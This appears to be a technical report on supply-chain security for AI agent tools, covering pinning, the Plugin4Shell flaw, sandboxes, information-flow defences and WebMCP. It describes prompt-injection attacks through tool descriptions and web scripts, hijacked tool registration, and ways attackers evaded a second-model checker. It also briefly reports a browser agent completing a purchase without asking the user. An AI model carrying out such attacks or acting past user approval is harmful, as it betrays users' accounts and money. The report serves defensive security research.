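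Majeed, Mahmoud and Nadi (2026), in *An Empirical Study of Model Context Protocol Applications*, came closest to studying how agents load tools. They used a language model to classify 1,723 applications on GitHub that connect to MCP servers. About 85% kept their list of servers in a file, and researchers could in principle search public projects for these files. But the file names varied, so a search would miss many. It would also mostly find developers' settings, which may not resemble those of other users.

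The same study found that only 37.2% of the applications required a person's approval before a tool ran. In the others, the model could call any enabled tool, so a harmful combination of tools could run before anyone saw it.

It is unclear how often agents combine servers. Guo and colleagues examined 341 clients in 2025 and found that 80.9% could connect to only one server at a time. This figure probably understates how common combinations are, because a small experimental client counts as much as Cursor or Claude Desktop, which can connect to several servers.

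Some researchers have estimated the risk of combining servers without observational data. *MCP Poses Security Risks* reports an analysis by Golan Yosef of Pynt, a security company, in which the risk rises from 9% with one server to 92% with ten. If each server independently carried a 9% risk, ten would give 1 − 0.91^10, or about 61%. Yosef's figure is presumably higher because some weaknesses arise only when servers work together. His analysis estimates the risk of loading ten servers but not how many people load that many.

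The companies that make agent clients can count how often users load particular servers together more easily than outside researchers can. They could publish the totals without revealing any individual's settings, although even totals might expose rare combinations.

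## Pinning and signing agent tools

Pinning fixes a component to one exact version. For an agent tool, it is meant to keep the tool the same after someone has reviewed and approved it. On the web, Subresource Integrity (SRI) can pin a script with one hash because the script is one file. An agent tool has more parts, and a hash can't cover all of them.

### What a hash can cover

| Part of the tool | Can a client check it against a hash? |
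|---|---|
| The code of a local server, or a skill's own files | Yes |
| Dependencies, the other packages that code uses | Yes, if someone has recorded an exact version and hash for each |
| Tool descriptions | Yes, but only the text the server sends to this client |
| A remote server | The client can fix the address, but it can't check the code behind it |
| Instructions the agent fetches while it works | Only if the tool's author supplied a hash for them |

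Adding an exact version number to a server's configuration entry keeps the package's own code from changing, since npm doesn't let publishers reuse a version number. But the package may accept a range of versions for its dependencies. If it accepts any 1.x release of a library, two people who install the same pinned server a month apart can get different code. A lock file prevents this by listing the exact version and hash of every dependency.

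Scanners can find unpinned dependencies fairly reliably. Of the 42 cases Kraishan checked by hand, 39 were real, the best result for any class of weakness. Kraishan rated the weakness low in severity, presumably because it does no harm until someone publishes a malicious version of a dependency.

Pinning a local server's code does not necessarily pin its tool descriptions. The server generates them when it runs, so the same code could send different descriptions next month. A safer client would hash the descriptions as well as the package.

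The operator of a remote server can change what a tool does without changing its description. Like postmark-mcp's author, the operator of an e-mail tool could add a blind copy to every message, but users wouldn't have to install a new version. Red Hat (2026) points out that a remote server's answers can change without any change to the plugin's repository, so the new behavior isn't reviewed there.

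The hash also doesn't cover instructions fetched from a web page, like those in AIR's landing-page skill. Snyk's *claude-plugins-reference-2026* (2026), an automated audit shown on skills.sh, includes a warning for this, "runtime URL that controls agent". An author could publish a hash of the page, but then every correction to the page would break the skill.

### Integrity, provenance and safety

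A matching hash establishes integrity, meaning that the files have not changed. Provenance refers to who published them. Neither shows whether the tool is safe.

Pinning postmark-mcp to version 1.0.15 would have protected a user from the malicious 1.0.16, but a user who first installed 1.0.16 and pinned it would have kept the malware. A provenance check could have warned both users, because Postmark had not published the package. It would have been less effective against the polyfill.io attack, because the domain's new owner controlled it legitimately.

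Pinning a malicious tool only preserves the attack, so safety depends on someone examining the tool. The agent can't be relied on to refuse harmful instructions. *Malicious Skill Files and the Agent Plugins Supply Chain* (2026) reports an August study in which Yang and colleagues tested 2,826 malicious skill files. The attacks worked about 96% of the time on Google's Gemini CLI and 72% to 74% of the time on Qwen Code.

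### Plugin4Shell

A marketplace for coding agents often lists a plugin by the address of its repository. Most repositories use Git, which records a project's history as a series of snapshots called commits. Git identifies each commit by a hash calculated from its contents. Authors can also refer to a commit by the name of a branch, which normally moves to each new commit, or a tag, which usually marks one release.

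Branch and tag names make poor pins because an author can point them at different code. *Clarifying our external plugin policy*, from the GitHub Copilot plugin marketplace Awesome Copilot, acknowledges that if an entry points to a plugin's default branch, the plugin could change after review without the maintainers' knowledge. Tags can move too. Semgrep's *Speedrunning SHA pinning for GitHub Actions org-wide* describes an attack on tj-actions/changed-files, a component used in automated builds. The attackers pointed every release tag at a malicious commit, so projects that referred to the component by tag ran the attackers' code.

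Pinning to a full commit hash should prevent this. GitHub tells Copilot users that plugins pinned to one are "immune to force-pushes or tag/branch moves", which can change which commit a branch or tag name refers to.

In September 2026, AIR disclosed that four coding agents did not enforce such pins, a flaw it called Plugin4Shell. The agents requested the pinned commit from Git but never checked which commit they received. Git allows a branch name to look exactly like a commit hash, and its checkout command selects the branch if both exist. Whoever controlled a plugin's repository could therefore name a branch after the approved commit's hash and put different code there. The agent would install that code and report that it had installed the pinned commit.

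A browser that enforces SRI computes the hash of the file it received. The agents had left out this step. It takes about one extra line, shown here as simplified shell commands:

```
git checkout "$pin"
test "$(git rev-parse HEAD)" = "$pin" || exit 1
```

The first line requests the pinned commit. The second gets the hash of the commit Git supplied and stops if it differs from the pin. Gemini CLI had a slightly different flaw. It fetched the right commit, but a branch with a particular name could then make it use other code.

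The attacker had to control the plugin's repository, whether as its author, a new owner or someone who had stolen the author's password. The attack could work even if the marketplace was honest, and in some cases the user did not have to do anything. *When Your AI Coding Agent Becomes the Attack Vector* (Trent, 2026) explains that Claude Code and OpenAI's Codex update plugins automatically by default, though in Claude Code this default does not apply to third-party marketplaces.

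AIR's announcement says the flaw affected millions of agents. That figure seems to include everyone who used the four products, and probably far fewer people were exposed. AIR notes that a marketplace could block the branch-name trick by accepting only repositories on hosts that refuse such names, which in practice means GitHub. Plugins stored on GitHub were therefore apparently safe from that version of the attack, though not from the one against Gemini CLI. Nobody has published a count of the plugins stored elsewhere.

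AIR also calls Plugin4Shell the first supply-chain vulnerability of the agent ecosystem, although GitGuardian had found the flaw in Smithery's hosting service more than a year earlier. AIR sells a plugin marketplace and says its customers were not affected.

### How the four vendors responded

AIR built working demonstrations in May and reported the flaw to all four vendors in June. According to The Hacker News, none of them had published a security advisory by September 18. The technology site Digital Matters also found none on the vendors' public pages on September 27, so there is no vendor account to compare with AIR's.

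| Agent | Response | Public trace of the response |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Code | Fixed in version 2.1.179, dated June 16 | The release notes do not mention the fix |
| Codex | Fixed in version 0.146.0, dated July 29 | The changelog includes "Verify Git plugin SHA checkouts" |
| GitHub Copilot | No fix when AIR published on September 17 | Digital Matters found no changelog entry about such a check |
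| Gemini CLI | No fix planned, because Google is retiring it | Google had moved consumer users to another tool in June |

The Codex release date comes from Tech Dev Notes' *Codex CLI 0.146.0* (2026). OpenAI's changelog entry is the best public confirmation of AIR's findings because it describes the missing check. Anthropic confirmed its fix to AIR, and Google told AIR in August that it would not patch Gemini CLI, as The Next Web also reported.

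Copilot's position is less clear. GitHub's assurance about pinned plugins conflicts with AIR's finding. GitHub kept the assurance in its documentation after the disclosure, but does not seem to have disputed the finding publicly. GitHub lists pinning to a commit as a new feature in the release notes for a test version of Copilot's command-line tool. That version seems to date from about July, a month after AIR's report. GitHub may have added the feature without the check despite the warning, or AIR may have tested another version of Copilot in June.

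### Remembering what the user approved

A client can pin a server's tool definitions itself by storing a hash of each one when the user first approves the server, then asking for approval again if one changes. SSH, a program for logging in to remote computers, handles server keys similarly. Invariant Labs built this kind of check for tool descriptions into MCP-Scan in 2025, and Kraishan also recommends that clients pin what they load.

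This would catch a server that adds hostile instructions to its descriptions after approval. It would not help if the descriptions were hostile from the start, or if a remote server changed only its code.

The client could also remember the server's host and ask the user for approval again if the host changes. Under the protocol, clients that have already installed a server get no notice of such a move, according to Kraishan. These prompts would be rare, which matters because too many would teach users to approve everything. Kraishan found that 370 servers had moved in about a year, a little under 5% of the roughly 7,800 with a remote address. The 7,800 figure assumes that these servers make up the same share of all servers as they do of version records. Many had been listed for only part of the year, so the full-year rate is probably higher, and a user with ten of them might see about one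 prompt a year.

Changes to tool definitions would cause more prompts. Nobody has measured how often definitions change, but Bharti found that 3.3% of servers changed their registry description within 30 days. If definitions changed equally often, a user with ten servers would see

10 × 0.033 × 365/30 ≈ 4 prompts a year

That is probably still few enough for people to read. The number could be much higher for users with servers under active development.

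The official MCP registry has no field for tool definitions, so a client can only compare what a server sends today with what it sent the same client before. If the registry stored the definitions for each release, the client could compare them with the published copy. This would expose a server that has sent altered descriptions to a few chosen users since their first connection.

### Signatures and verified names

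A hash changes with every update, but a publisher can sign many versions with the same key. The client then checks that each version comes from whoever holds that key. ETDI, which Bhatt, Narajala and Habler proposed in 2025, applies this idea to MCP. Publishers sign each tool definition along with its version and the permissions it needs, and the client asks for approval again if any of these change.

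An outsider can't easily alter a signed definition, but someone who steals the key or a company that buys the project can sign malicious versions.

The official MCP registry verifies names instead. At its launch in September 2025, publishers had to log in to a GitHub account to use a name based on it, or prove control of a domain to use a name based on that domain. The registry also checked that the server name in a listed package matched the name in the registry. Under these rules, a stranger could not have published a server under Postmark's domain but could still have used "postmark" in the rest of a name. When a domain changes hands, the new owner also gains control of its verified names.

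Package registries such as npm have had years to add protections like signing and proof of origin. Kraishan writes that these are largely absent for MCP. Rostamzadeh, Narula and colleagues (2026) reached a similar conclusion in *MCP-DPT*, where they listed attacks on MCP and assigned each to the part of the system that first had the authority and information to stop it. They found that existing defences mostly concern individual tools, with gaps in the supply chain, network connections and the applications that run agents. Their results do not show which gap is most urgent, because the assignments do not reflect how common each attack is.

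Current standards leave most of these checks to clients. The July 2026 MCP specification lets clients accept a changed tool list without asking the user. In August, OpenAI, Microsoft, Amazon's cloud division and two other companies published Agent Plugins 1.0, a common plugin format. GitHub's list of the fields allowed in a plugin's main file includes an optional version number but no hash or signature. Copilot's marketplaces can record a commit hash in their own entry for the plugin, but this is also optional. The marketplace entry is a better place for the hash than the plugin itself, because an attacker who controls the plugin could change a hash stored inside it.

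### Missing security fixes

Pinning a tool blocks security fixes as well as malicious updates. Pinning an early version of postmark-mcp would have protected its users, but pinning mcp-remote to a version before 0.1.16 would have left its users with a serious flaw.

One compromise is to wait a few days before installing an update. This works if someone else discovers the problem in the meantime, and that depends on the registry. Waiting one day would have avoided the Paperclip attacker's packages on PyPI, but users of skills.sh who waited two weeks would still have received the malicious set-up guide. Waiting also delays fixes, and attackers can study a published fix to find the flaw in older versions. An exception for urgent fixes would help, but a malicious publisher could also label an update urgent.

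Marketplaces can do some of this work for their users. If the maintainers review each new release before they move the pin, one review serves everyone, and automatic updates deliver only reviewed code. Copilot's command-line tool updates plugins from Awesome Copilot at the start of each session in a folder the user trusts. Users must turn on automatic updates themselves for marketplaces they add, and a project's settings can't do it for them. Maintainers who review releases have to keep up with every plugin they list, and a hurried review could approve a harmful version for everyone.

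Companies can run their own marketplace. JFrog's *Stop Treating Coding Agent Plugins Like Settings* advertises a product that records which machines downloaded each version of a plugin, so that staff can find the affected machines when someone discovers a flaw. That makes pinning less risky, provided someone acts on the record. The record would omit skills and servers that employees install by other routes. In November GitHub gave companies a setting to close those routes in Copilot by requiring skills, MCP servers and other additions to come through plugins, according to KBY Technologies' *GitHub Copilot Plugin-Only Setting and Agent 365 Audit Streaming*.

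Even careful pinning depends on an up-to-date agent. A company that had pinned every plugin but postponed updating Claude Code would still have been vulnerable to Plugin4Shell. Anthropic's release notes gave no reason to update promptly.

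## Limiting what a loaded agent tool can do

Pinning keeps a tool from changing, but a pinned tool can still be malicious from the start or contain a flaw. Users then depend on whatever restricts the tool while it runs. Agent products combine several partial limits, and the defaults are often loose.

### Five kinds of limit

An operating-system sandbox controls which files a program can open and whether it can use the network. The Model Context Protocol recommends a sandbox for local servers but does not require one, and Claude Desktop starts these servers with the user's full account permissions. Some products run the whole agent in a container or virtual machine. *Towards Practically-Secure Tools for AI Agents* (Adam, Lu and colleagues, 2026) points out that this prevents damage to the user's files but also keeps useful changes from reaching them. Anthropic has developed a lighter sandbox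 that wraps a whole tool server and applies one fixed policy to everything the server does.

Browser agents differ in how isolated they are from the user's accounts and files. *Mind the Web* (Shapira, Gandhi and colleagues, 2025) describes three arrangements. An agent that runs as a browser extension has access to the user's logged-in sessions. One that opens a fresh browser on the user's computer starts without those sessions but can still reach local files. An agent on a remote machine, such as OpenAI's Operator, starts with access to neither, although the user may log in to sites while using it.

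Network rules restrict which hosts a tool can contact. A local server running under the user's account can normally contact any host. Google (2026) advises developers of browser agents to allow only sites relevant to the user's task.

Narrow credentials limit what a tool can do in the user's online accounts. In practice, credentials can be very broad, as when users gave the GitHub server blanket access to their repositories.

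Applications differ in when they require the user's approval. Claude Desktop requires it before each file operation, but most of the applications that Majeed and colleagues studied did not require it before a tool ran. *What It Is, Not What It Says* (Iqbal, 2026) describes a test in which researchers asked Comet, Perplexity's browser agent, to buy a watch from a fake Walmart store. In some runs, Comet filled in the saved card details and completed the purchase without asking the user. By default, the MCP server of the browser tool agent-browser lists the tools that web pages offer, but the agent can't call them until the user enables this.

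The last kind of limit, information-flow control, tracks where data came from and where it may go. It remains mostly a research technique. According to *SPIDES* (Zverev, Kim and colleagues, 2026), most deployed defences against planted instructions rely on probabilistic methods, such as training the model to resist them or filtering its input.

### An e-mail tool that copies messages

Suppose a user asks an agent to e-mail a contract to Ana. The agent calls an e-mail tool with Ana's address, and the tool's code blind-copies a stranger, as postmark-mcp did. The tool then passes the message to the mail service.

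| Limit | Does it stop the copy? |
|---|---|
| A sandbox that blocks access to the user's files | No. The agent has already given the tool the message |
| A network rule that allows only the mail service | No. The copy leaves through that service, though the rule would stop a tool that sent it straight to its author's server |
| A credential that permits sending but not reading | No. It protects old mail, but the tool still has to send |
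| An approval prompt | No. The user sees the call that the model requested, which names only Ana |
| A rule on recipients | Yes, if the check comes after the tool's code has prepared the message |

Permission to send mail can't separate the honest message from the copy, because both are mail. A rule on recipients can:

recipients of the outgoing message ⊆ recipients the user approved

Here the outgoing set is {Ana, stranger} and the approved set is {Ana}. The stranger is not in the approved set, so the message does not go out.

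Where this check happens matters. A client that inspects only the model's call would find Ana's address and let the call through. A network filter would usually not catch a violation either, because the connection to the mail service is encrypted. The mail service could enforce the rule itself, or a small trusted program could hold the credential and send the messages, so that the e-mail tool could only prepare them.

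Neither arrangement helps if the e-mail tool is a remote server. Its operator receives the contract along with the request and can keep a copy without sending any extra mail.

### Checking what a tool's code can do

A client could set better limits if it knew what a tool's code was able to do. Adam and colleagues, at Brown University, built a prototype that tries to find out. Their example is a tool that writes a file, as its description promises, but also reports the file's size to an outside server. The system works in four steps:

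1. The tool's developer puts a small sandbox around each operation that touches files or the network.
2. An analyser reads the code without running it and lists these operations, including any that the developer left unprotected. It also checks that the code can't alter the sandboxes' settings.
3. The server sends this list to the client when they connect.
4. Before each call, the client compares the list with the policy for the current task. It blocks the call or sends settings for the sandboxes, such as the one folder in which the tool may write.

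The analyser and the sandboxes make up for each other's weaknesses. The analyser can't determine in advance which file a tool will write, so on its own it would have to reject any tool that could write anywhere. A sandbox can check the actual file name, but only if the developer remembered to add the sandbox.

Adam and colleagues tested three programming tasks, each in a legitimate version and a harmful one. They recorded sessions with two Claude Haiku models and replayed them under four kinds of protection.

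| Protection | Harmful versions blocked | Legitimate versions allowed |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0 of 3 | 3 of 3 |
| Anthropic's sandbox with a fixed policy | 1 of 3 | 2 of 3 |
| Code analysis alone | 3 of 3 | 2 of 3 |
| Code analysis with small sandboxes | 3 of 3 | 3 of 3 |

In one task, the agent copied a settings file into a project and later published the project on GitHub. This was harmless unless the file contained a secret key. Both tools worked as intended, so the harm came from combining them. The fixed policy allowed the task whether or not the file contained a key, whereas the prototype could hide the file or cut off network access for that one call.

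Three tasks show that the design can work but not how often it would. The researchers assumed that a correct policy already existed for every request, though obtaining one may be the hardest part in practice. They also did not measure how much the system slows tools down. The prototype handles only tools written in Rust. The same analysis is harder for Python and JavaScript, the languages of many MCP servers, and would wrongly reject more tools. A remote server would need special hardware to prove that it runs the code the analyser examined.

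The prototype probably wouldn't block the secret copy to the stranger, because it limits network access by domain and the copy goes to the permitted mail service. Blocking it would require a sandbox around the function that sends mail, with a rule about which recipients are allowed.

### One context for every origin

Limits on a tool's code do not stop its text from influencing the agent. In a browser, an advertisement in a frame can't press the checkout button on the surrounding page, because the frame and the page have different origins. But an agent that reads the page receives the advertisement and the rest of the page as text in one context, so the advertisement's text can lead the agent to press the button with the user's authority. Descriptions and results from different MCP servers mix in the same way, which is why a fake addition tool could redirect e-mail in Invariant Labs' experiment.

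Developers can restore some separation by dividing the work between models. In a design that Willison proposed in 2023, one model plans and calls tools, while a second model that can't call tools reads the untrusted text. The planner refers to that text by placeholders, so it can pass the text along without ever reading it.

Iqbal, who also co-wrote the 2023 study of ChatGPT plugins, built a system called INTACT that has the model consider each element of a page without seeing the text of the others, so an advertisement can't influence the decision about the checkout button. Ordinary software then carries out the model's plan and asks the user before acting on third-party content. When Iqbal planted attacks in copies of 1,091 real web pages, 73.1% got through with a conventional planner and 12.8% with INTACT. The attacks that got through with INTACT could at most trigger a request for the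 user's consent. Separating the elements disrupted 3.7% of tasks.

Even when separation stops an attacker from giving the planner instructions, the attacker may still give it false data, such as a wrong price or account number. Zverev and colleagues tested an earlier system that hid untrusted text and returned only restricted answers, such as numbers. The system blocked every planted instruction, but 43% to 63% of the attacks that used false data succeeded, depending on the model.

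Labels can deal with this by following the data. One label records whether a piece of information is trustworthy, and another lists who may read it. An e-mail's label can come from its headers, so that only the sender and recipients may read the message. When the agent combines information, only readers allowed for every part remain. If the user and Ana may read a contract, and the user and Ben may read a budget, then the permitted readers of a summary of both are

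{user, Ana} ∩ {user, Ben} = {user}

Ordinary software compares the labels with each requested action. It can stop the agent from e-mailing the summary to Ana even if the model follows a planted instruction.

Zverev and colleagues applied this idea to web pages in a system called SPIDES. Website operators label the parts of their pages, and the system hides untrusted or confidential parts from the planner. The planner can request access to a hidden part, but if that part is untrusted, the user must approve any later action that could use their account.

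The SPIDES evaluation used 28 linked websites built for the purpose, with 56 ordinary tasks and 56 attacks. In 50 of the attacks, if the attacker's instructions reached the planner, the test software replaced the planner's next actions with the attacker's. The results therefore show how well the system contains a fooled model, not how easily each model is fooled. SPIDES blocked every attack. Without protection, between 57.5% and 95.7% of attacks succeeded, depending on the model.

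| Model | Tasks completed without protection | Tasks completed with SPIDES |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 91% | 86% |
| GPT-5.6 Terra | 88% | 77% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 89% | 82% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 69% | 69% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 58% | 67% |

Claude Opus 5.5 did better with SPIDES because the model provider's safety filters refused some tasks that involved passwords or phishing messages, and SPIDES hid much of that material from the main model.

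The protection roughly doubled the estimated cost per task, from between $0.17 and $0.66 to between $0.37 and $1.42. Users also had to approve an average of 1.84 actions per completed task. The researchers assumed an ideal user who always recognised a dangerous request, so real users would let some attacks through.

SPIDES would not reliably catch the copied e-mail either. It records permitted readers as websites, so it can't always distinguish two recipients who use the same webmail site. It also depends on website operators to write accurate labels, and a hijacked third-party script could change those labels.

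Iqbal doubts that operators would do this work, given how slowly and incompletely they adopted Content Security Policy. INTACT instead records which script created or changed each element, which browsers don't normally do. On 1,270 real pages, browsers by default attributed 58.7% of third-party elements to the site itself. But INTACT's monitoring code also runs in the page, so a hostile script might tamper with it unless browser makers build it into the browser.

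### Tools offered by web pages

WebMCP, a proposed browser feature, lets a web page offer tools directly to an agent. The page registers a tool with a few lines of JavaScript, simplified here:

```js
document.modelContext.registerTool({
  name: "checkout",
  description: "Pay for the items in the cart",
  execute: payForCart
});
```

An agent in the browser can then call "checkout" instead of looking for the right button. The page's own code handles the call in the user's logged-in session.

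Chrome began a public trial of WebMCP in version 149. The trial runs through version 156, and ChatGPT's built-in browser also supports WebMCP, according to Nabors (2026) in *WebMCP connects the Web to AI Assistants and Agents*. By late August OpenAI, Shopify and Cloudflare were putting it into live products, according to Southern (2026) in *WebMCP Connects AI Agents To Actions Inside Websites*. WebMCP is still a draft from a community group at W3C, the web's main standards body, and is not yet on the standards track. The group has begun moving it to a working group, a step towards a standard. At the group's August meeting, W3C's architecture, privacy and security reviewers had not yet responded, and a description of the likely threats was still a draft, according to W3C's *WebML CG Teleconference* (2026).

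WebMCP extends the web's old problem with third-party scripts to agents. According to Google, a frame from another origin can register tools only if the site adds `allow="tools"` to it. But a third-party script loaded directly into the page has the page's origin, so it can register tools without that permission.

A third-party script can already read the page and whatever the visitor types there, and an agent gives it a chance to get more. Huang (2025), of Microsoft, notes in *Privacy and security considerations for WebMCP* that agents may carry information from several websites, along with the user's browsing history and payment details. A hostile tool can request these as inputs, even if the user never entered them on that page.

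The group developing WebMCP has discussed parts of the problem. At its March meeting, one participant worried that an advertiser in a frame could register a tool described as the real checkout tool. In April the group took up an issue titled "Protecting tools from 3P scripts", but according to the W3C minutes, the discussion was about frames. The group decided to let a page choose which other origins can use its tools, which does not separate scripts within the same origin.

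### Tests with hostile page scripts

*WebMCP Tool Surface Poisoning*, which came out in June, tested what a compromised advertising script could do. Three models worked through four kinds of task, including a purchase and a driver update. An attack counted as successful if the agent called the hostile tool and the tool sent task data to the attacker.

The most reliable method was to register a tool before the site could register its own under the same name. The agent then found only the fake, and the attack worked every time. But the user's task finished in only 17% of runs, so many users would notice a problem. A hostile tool that described itself as a required step succeeded in 59% of runs on average, but 81% of tasks still finished, which makes the theft easier to miss.

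Marking a hostile tool as read-only also helped it succeed. With a neutral description, the tool never succeeded without the mark but did in 87% of runs with it. The script that registers a tool also writes the mark, and nothing in the test checked whether it was true.

In August, the same four researchers published a possible defence in *WebMCP-Phalanx* (Lee, Chang and colleagues, 2026). They gave every script a secret credential for each tool it registered, and required that credential to replace or remove the tool. Without the credentials, attempts to replace or remove another script's tools succeeded in 20 of 20 runs. With them, none succeeded. A hostile script could still register a name first and receive a valid credential for its own tool.

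Credentials also did not reduce successful attacks through misleading tool descriptions. These attacks succeeded in 69 of 80 runs without protection and in 71 of 80 when the agent received only labels based on the credentials. None succeeded when a second model without access to tools read the descriptions first. Successful attacks hidden in tools' results fell from 42 to 2 out of 80. With this protection, the agent completed 56 of 80 tasks under attack, not significantly fewer than the 61 it completed with no attack and no protection.

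An attacker who knew how the second model worked did much better, bypassing it with 15 of 16 descriptions. The attacker moved the persuasive part into the tool's name, which the agent could act on before the second model finished its check. Lee and colleagues suggest holding all tool calls until the check is complete.

Both studies used attacks that the researchers wrote, and the defence imitated browser features with JavaScript. The studies are good evidence that the draft leaves a gap, but they provide little evidence of how often anyone will exploit it.

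Google's guidance only partly addresses that gap. Google advises site developers to share tools only with origins they trust, mark tools that return untrusted content, and mark those with serious consequences so that the browser or agent can ask for confirmation. The guidance does not cover hostile scripts within the page's own origin. Google advises agent developers to assume that a tool changes something unless its description or read-only mark indicates otherwise, but a hostile script controls both. Google also suggests having a separate model compare each planned call with the user's request, but a call to a fake "checkout" tool would match a request to buy something.

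Lee and colleagues propose two additions to WebMCP. The browser would record which script registered each tool, because a page's own JavaScript can't reliably determine this. The site would also declare which scripts it trusts to offer tools, much as a Content Security Policy lists permitted sources. An advertising script could then run on a shop's page but couldn't offer the agent a checkout tool. The site would have to keep its list up to date, and a trusted script would stay on the list even if its host were hijacked.

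## Why insecure loading paid, on the web and for agents

Many of the protections described so far take someone's time or reduce a site's income. The person who would lose that time or income is often not the one an attack would harm.

### Who gained and who lost on the web

A site that loaded a third-party script got something useful at once, usually for free. Google Analytics counted its visitors, an ad tag brought in money, and a shared library loaded quickly and needed no upkeep. If an attacker later altered the script, the visitors had their passwords or card details stolen.

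Visitors got less in return. Nikiforakis and colleagues concluded that six of the ten most widely included scripts of 2012 did not directly benefit the user. These six measured traffic, tracked people, did market research or showed ads. Three of the six were versions of Google Analytics, and counting them as one script lowers the share to four out of eight. Visitors did benefit indirectly, since advertising paid for many free pages.

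A made-up example shows why a sensible site owner might still load a risky script. Suppose a script earns a shop £5,000 a year, and attackers have a 0.1% chance of hijacking it in that time. A hijacking would cost the shop £1 million, and its customers and their banks £9 million. The expected yearly losses are

shop: 0.001 × £1 million = £1,000

everyone together: 0.001 × £10 million = £10,000

The shop comes out £4,000 ahead by loading the script, although everyone together comes out £5,000 behind.

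Probably few sites did this calculation, because adding a script was so easy. Providers published snippets of code that took a minute to copy and paste. Tag managers, such as Google Tag Manager, made it even easier. Once a developer has added the tag manager's script, marketing staff can add others through a separate website without changing the shop's code. They see how a new script affects sales, but the security staff may not know it is there.

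A script can also end up on a page its provider did not intend it for. Inbenta said that, because of the security risk, it had not intended its chat script for Ticketmaster's payment page, according to Cripps' *Check your chat bots*.

### How HTTPS became normal

The spread of HTTPS, the encrypted way of loading web pages, shows that millions of site owners can change their habits. *HTTPS by default* (Thompson, Acer and colleagues, 2025) reports that HTTPS rose from 30% to 45% of page visits in Chrome in 2015 to between 95% and 99% around 2020. In 2025 HTTP Archive found that 98.8% of requests from mobile pages used it.

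During the rise, browsers began to label unencrypted pages "Not secure", and certificates became free. A certificate lets a browser confirm that it has reached the right site. Site owners used to pay up to a few hundred dollars for one, install it by hand and renew it every year or two. Let's Encrypt, a non-profit issuer, began giving away certificates through an automated process in December 2015.

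The University of Michigan, which helped found Let's Encrypt, credits the service's free certificates in *How Let's Encrypt doubled the percentage of secure websites in four years* (2019). *Let's Encrypt* (Aas et al., 2019) reports that most sites using the service were new to HTTPS. But of the 94,000 users that had stayed among the million most popular sites since 2015, 75% had previously had a certificate from another issuer. For them, Let's Encrypt mostly replaced a certificate they would have had anyway.

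Let's Encrypt probably mattered more to small sites, whose owners often leave the technical work to a hosting company. About 200 hosting companies built it into their systems, and some turned on HTTPS for every customer automatically.

Mirian, Thompson and colleagues, in *HTTPS Adoption in the Longtail*, examined the million most popular sites in August 2017. Among all but the top 10,000, 45% supported HTTPS. The age of a site and its server software had little to do with it, but the hosting company did. The researchers signed up with several companies as ordinary customers to see what each one offered:

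| Company | How a customer got HTTPS | Share of its less popular sites with HTTPS |
|---|---|---|
| Cloudflare | Free and automatic | 80.6% |
| Digital Ocean | The customer set it up | 50.7% |
| OVH | Free and automatic | 49.2% |
| GoDaddy | Usually for a fee | 23.8% |

Cloudflare and GoDaddy fit the idea that a free, automatic service causes adoption, but OVH does not. OVH offered the same convenience as Cloudflare, yet its sites adopted HTTPS no more than those of Digital Ocean, which left the work to its customers. Perhaps many of OVH's sites were older than its automatic service. Site owners who already cared about security may also have chosen Cloudflare. The study shows that low cost and convenience were correlated with HTTPS use, but not how much of the rise they caused.

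The evidence for browser pressure is no better. HTTP Archive partly credits browsers for the high figure, since they try HTTPS first and often warn users when it fails, but does not test this explanation. The warnings and the free certificates arrived in the same few years, and each probably made the other more effective, because site owners who wanted to avoid the warnings could get a certificate for free.

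Chrome's strictest measure came too late to explain the rise. Since October 2026, Chrome has asked all users for permission before opening an unencrypted connection to a public site, according to *Chrome Now Warns Before Insecure HTTP Connections* (DeBlasio, Trouton and colleagues, 2026). They write that when unencrypted sites were common, a label was the strongest warning a browser could give without spoiling the user's experience. By the time Google tested the new prompt, the median user saw it less than once a week. Google had also contacted the companies responsible for the most unencrypted visits. Thompson and colleagues write that for many of these companies, switching was not especially hard but had "simply not received attention".

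Securing third-party scripts is harder than encrypting connections. A site that removes risky scripts may lose its ads and visitor statistics, whereas a site that switches to HTTPS keeps both. Browsers also can't check whether a script is malicious the way they can check whether a connection is encrypted.

### Ready-made hashes, fines and card rules

There is better evidence of cause for Subresource Integrity (SRI), the browser check that compares a script with a hash. Chapuis and colleagues listed the 15 most common sources of outside files in 2019. Nine offered a snippet to copy. Four of those snippets included a hash, and all four were for code libraries. The five without a hash were for add-ons such as ads and social buttons.

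Ten domains supplied 94% of the files that sites loaded with a hash, and nine of the ten published snippets with hashes. This and the matching hashing methods in the jQuery and Bootstrap tags suggest that many developers got the protection because it was in the snippets they copied.

Fines, by contrast, were meant to make sites pay for some of the harm. In 2020 the Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), the UK's data protection regulator, fined British Airways £20 million and Ticketmaster £1.25 million for their 2018 breaches. Only the Ticketmaster case involved a script on a supplier's server. In its *Penalty Notice* (2020), the ICO still treated Ticketmaster as the data controller, the organisation legally responsible for its customers' data. The law firm Stephenson Harwood notes that the ICO rejected the argument that the supplier's part in the breach reduced this responsibility.

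The breach harmed banks and their customers long before Ticketmaster paid for it. It compromised about 60,000 Barclays customers' cards, and the bank Monzo replaced 6,000 cards, according to Hunton's *ICO Fines Ticketmaster £1.25 Million for Security Failures*. Several banks and card companies told Ticketmaster that they suspected fraud, but it failed to find the cause. Decision Marketing's *Ticketmaster drops GDPR appeal and pays £1.25m fine* reports that Ticketmaster eventually compensated more than a thousand customers without admitting liability, then dropped its appeal and paid the fine. Clark's *Ticketmaster settles with contractor Inbenta in UK data-breach case* (2022) reports that it also settled its dispute with Inbenta.

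The fine came to about 13 pence for each of the 9.4 million people the breach may have affected. In the shop example, a £1.25 million fine would raise the expected yearly loss from £1,000 to £2,250, and the script would still be worth loading. Only a fine above £4 million would change the decision.

The British Airways fine was much larger, at about £47 for each of nearly 430,000 people, but the regulator had first proposed £183 million. According to Bird & Bird's *Information Commissioner fines British Airways plc £20 million*, the fine would have been £30 million, but the regulator took off £6 million, partly for later security improvements and an offer to reimburse customers, and another £4 million because of the pandemic. Discounts like the first encourage companies to repair the damage after a breach more than to prevent one.

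It is hard to tell whether the fines made other sites more careful. SRI use was already growing faster in 2018 than in 2017, before either fine, and much of the later growth may come from a few large providers.

The card industry regulated the scripts themselves. Since March 31, 2025, its security standard, PCI DSS, has required businesses to list every script on their payment pages, record why each is there, authorise it and have a way to ensure its integrity, such as SRI. They must also check the pages for unauthorised changes, normally at least once a week. Banks and card companies enforce the standard through their contracts with shops, so the parties that pay for much of the fraud can demand precautions against it. However, many shops that leave the payment form entirely to another company need only confirm that their site is not vulnerable to script attacks.

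HTTP Archive found SRI on more pages in July 2025 than a year earlier, but this is weak evidence about the effect of the card rules. A payment page usually appears only after a customer has put something in a basket, so a crawler rarely reaches one.

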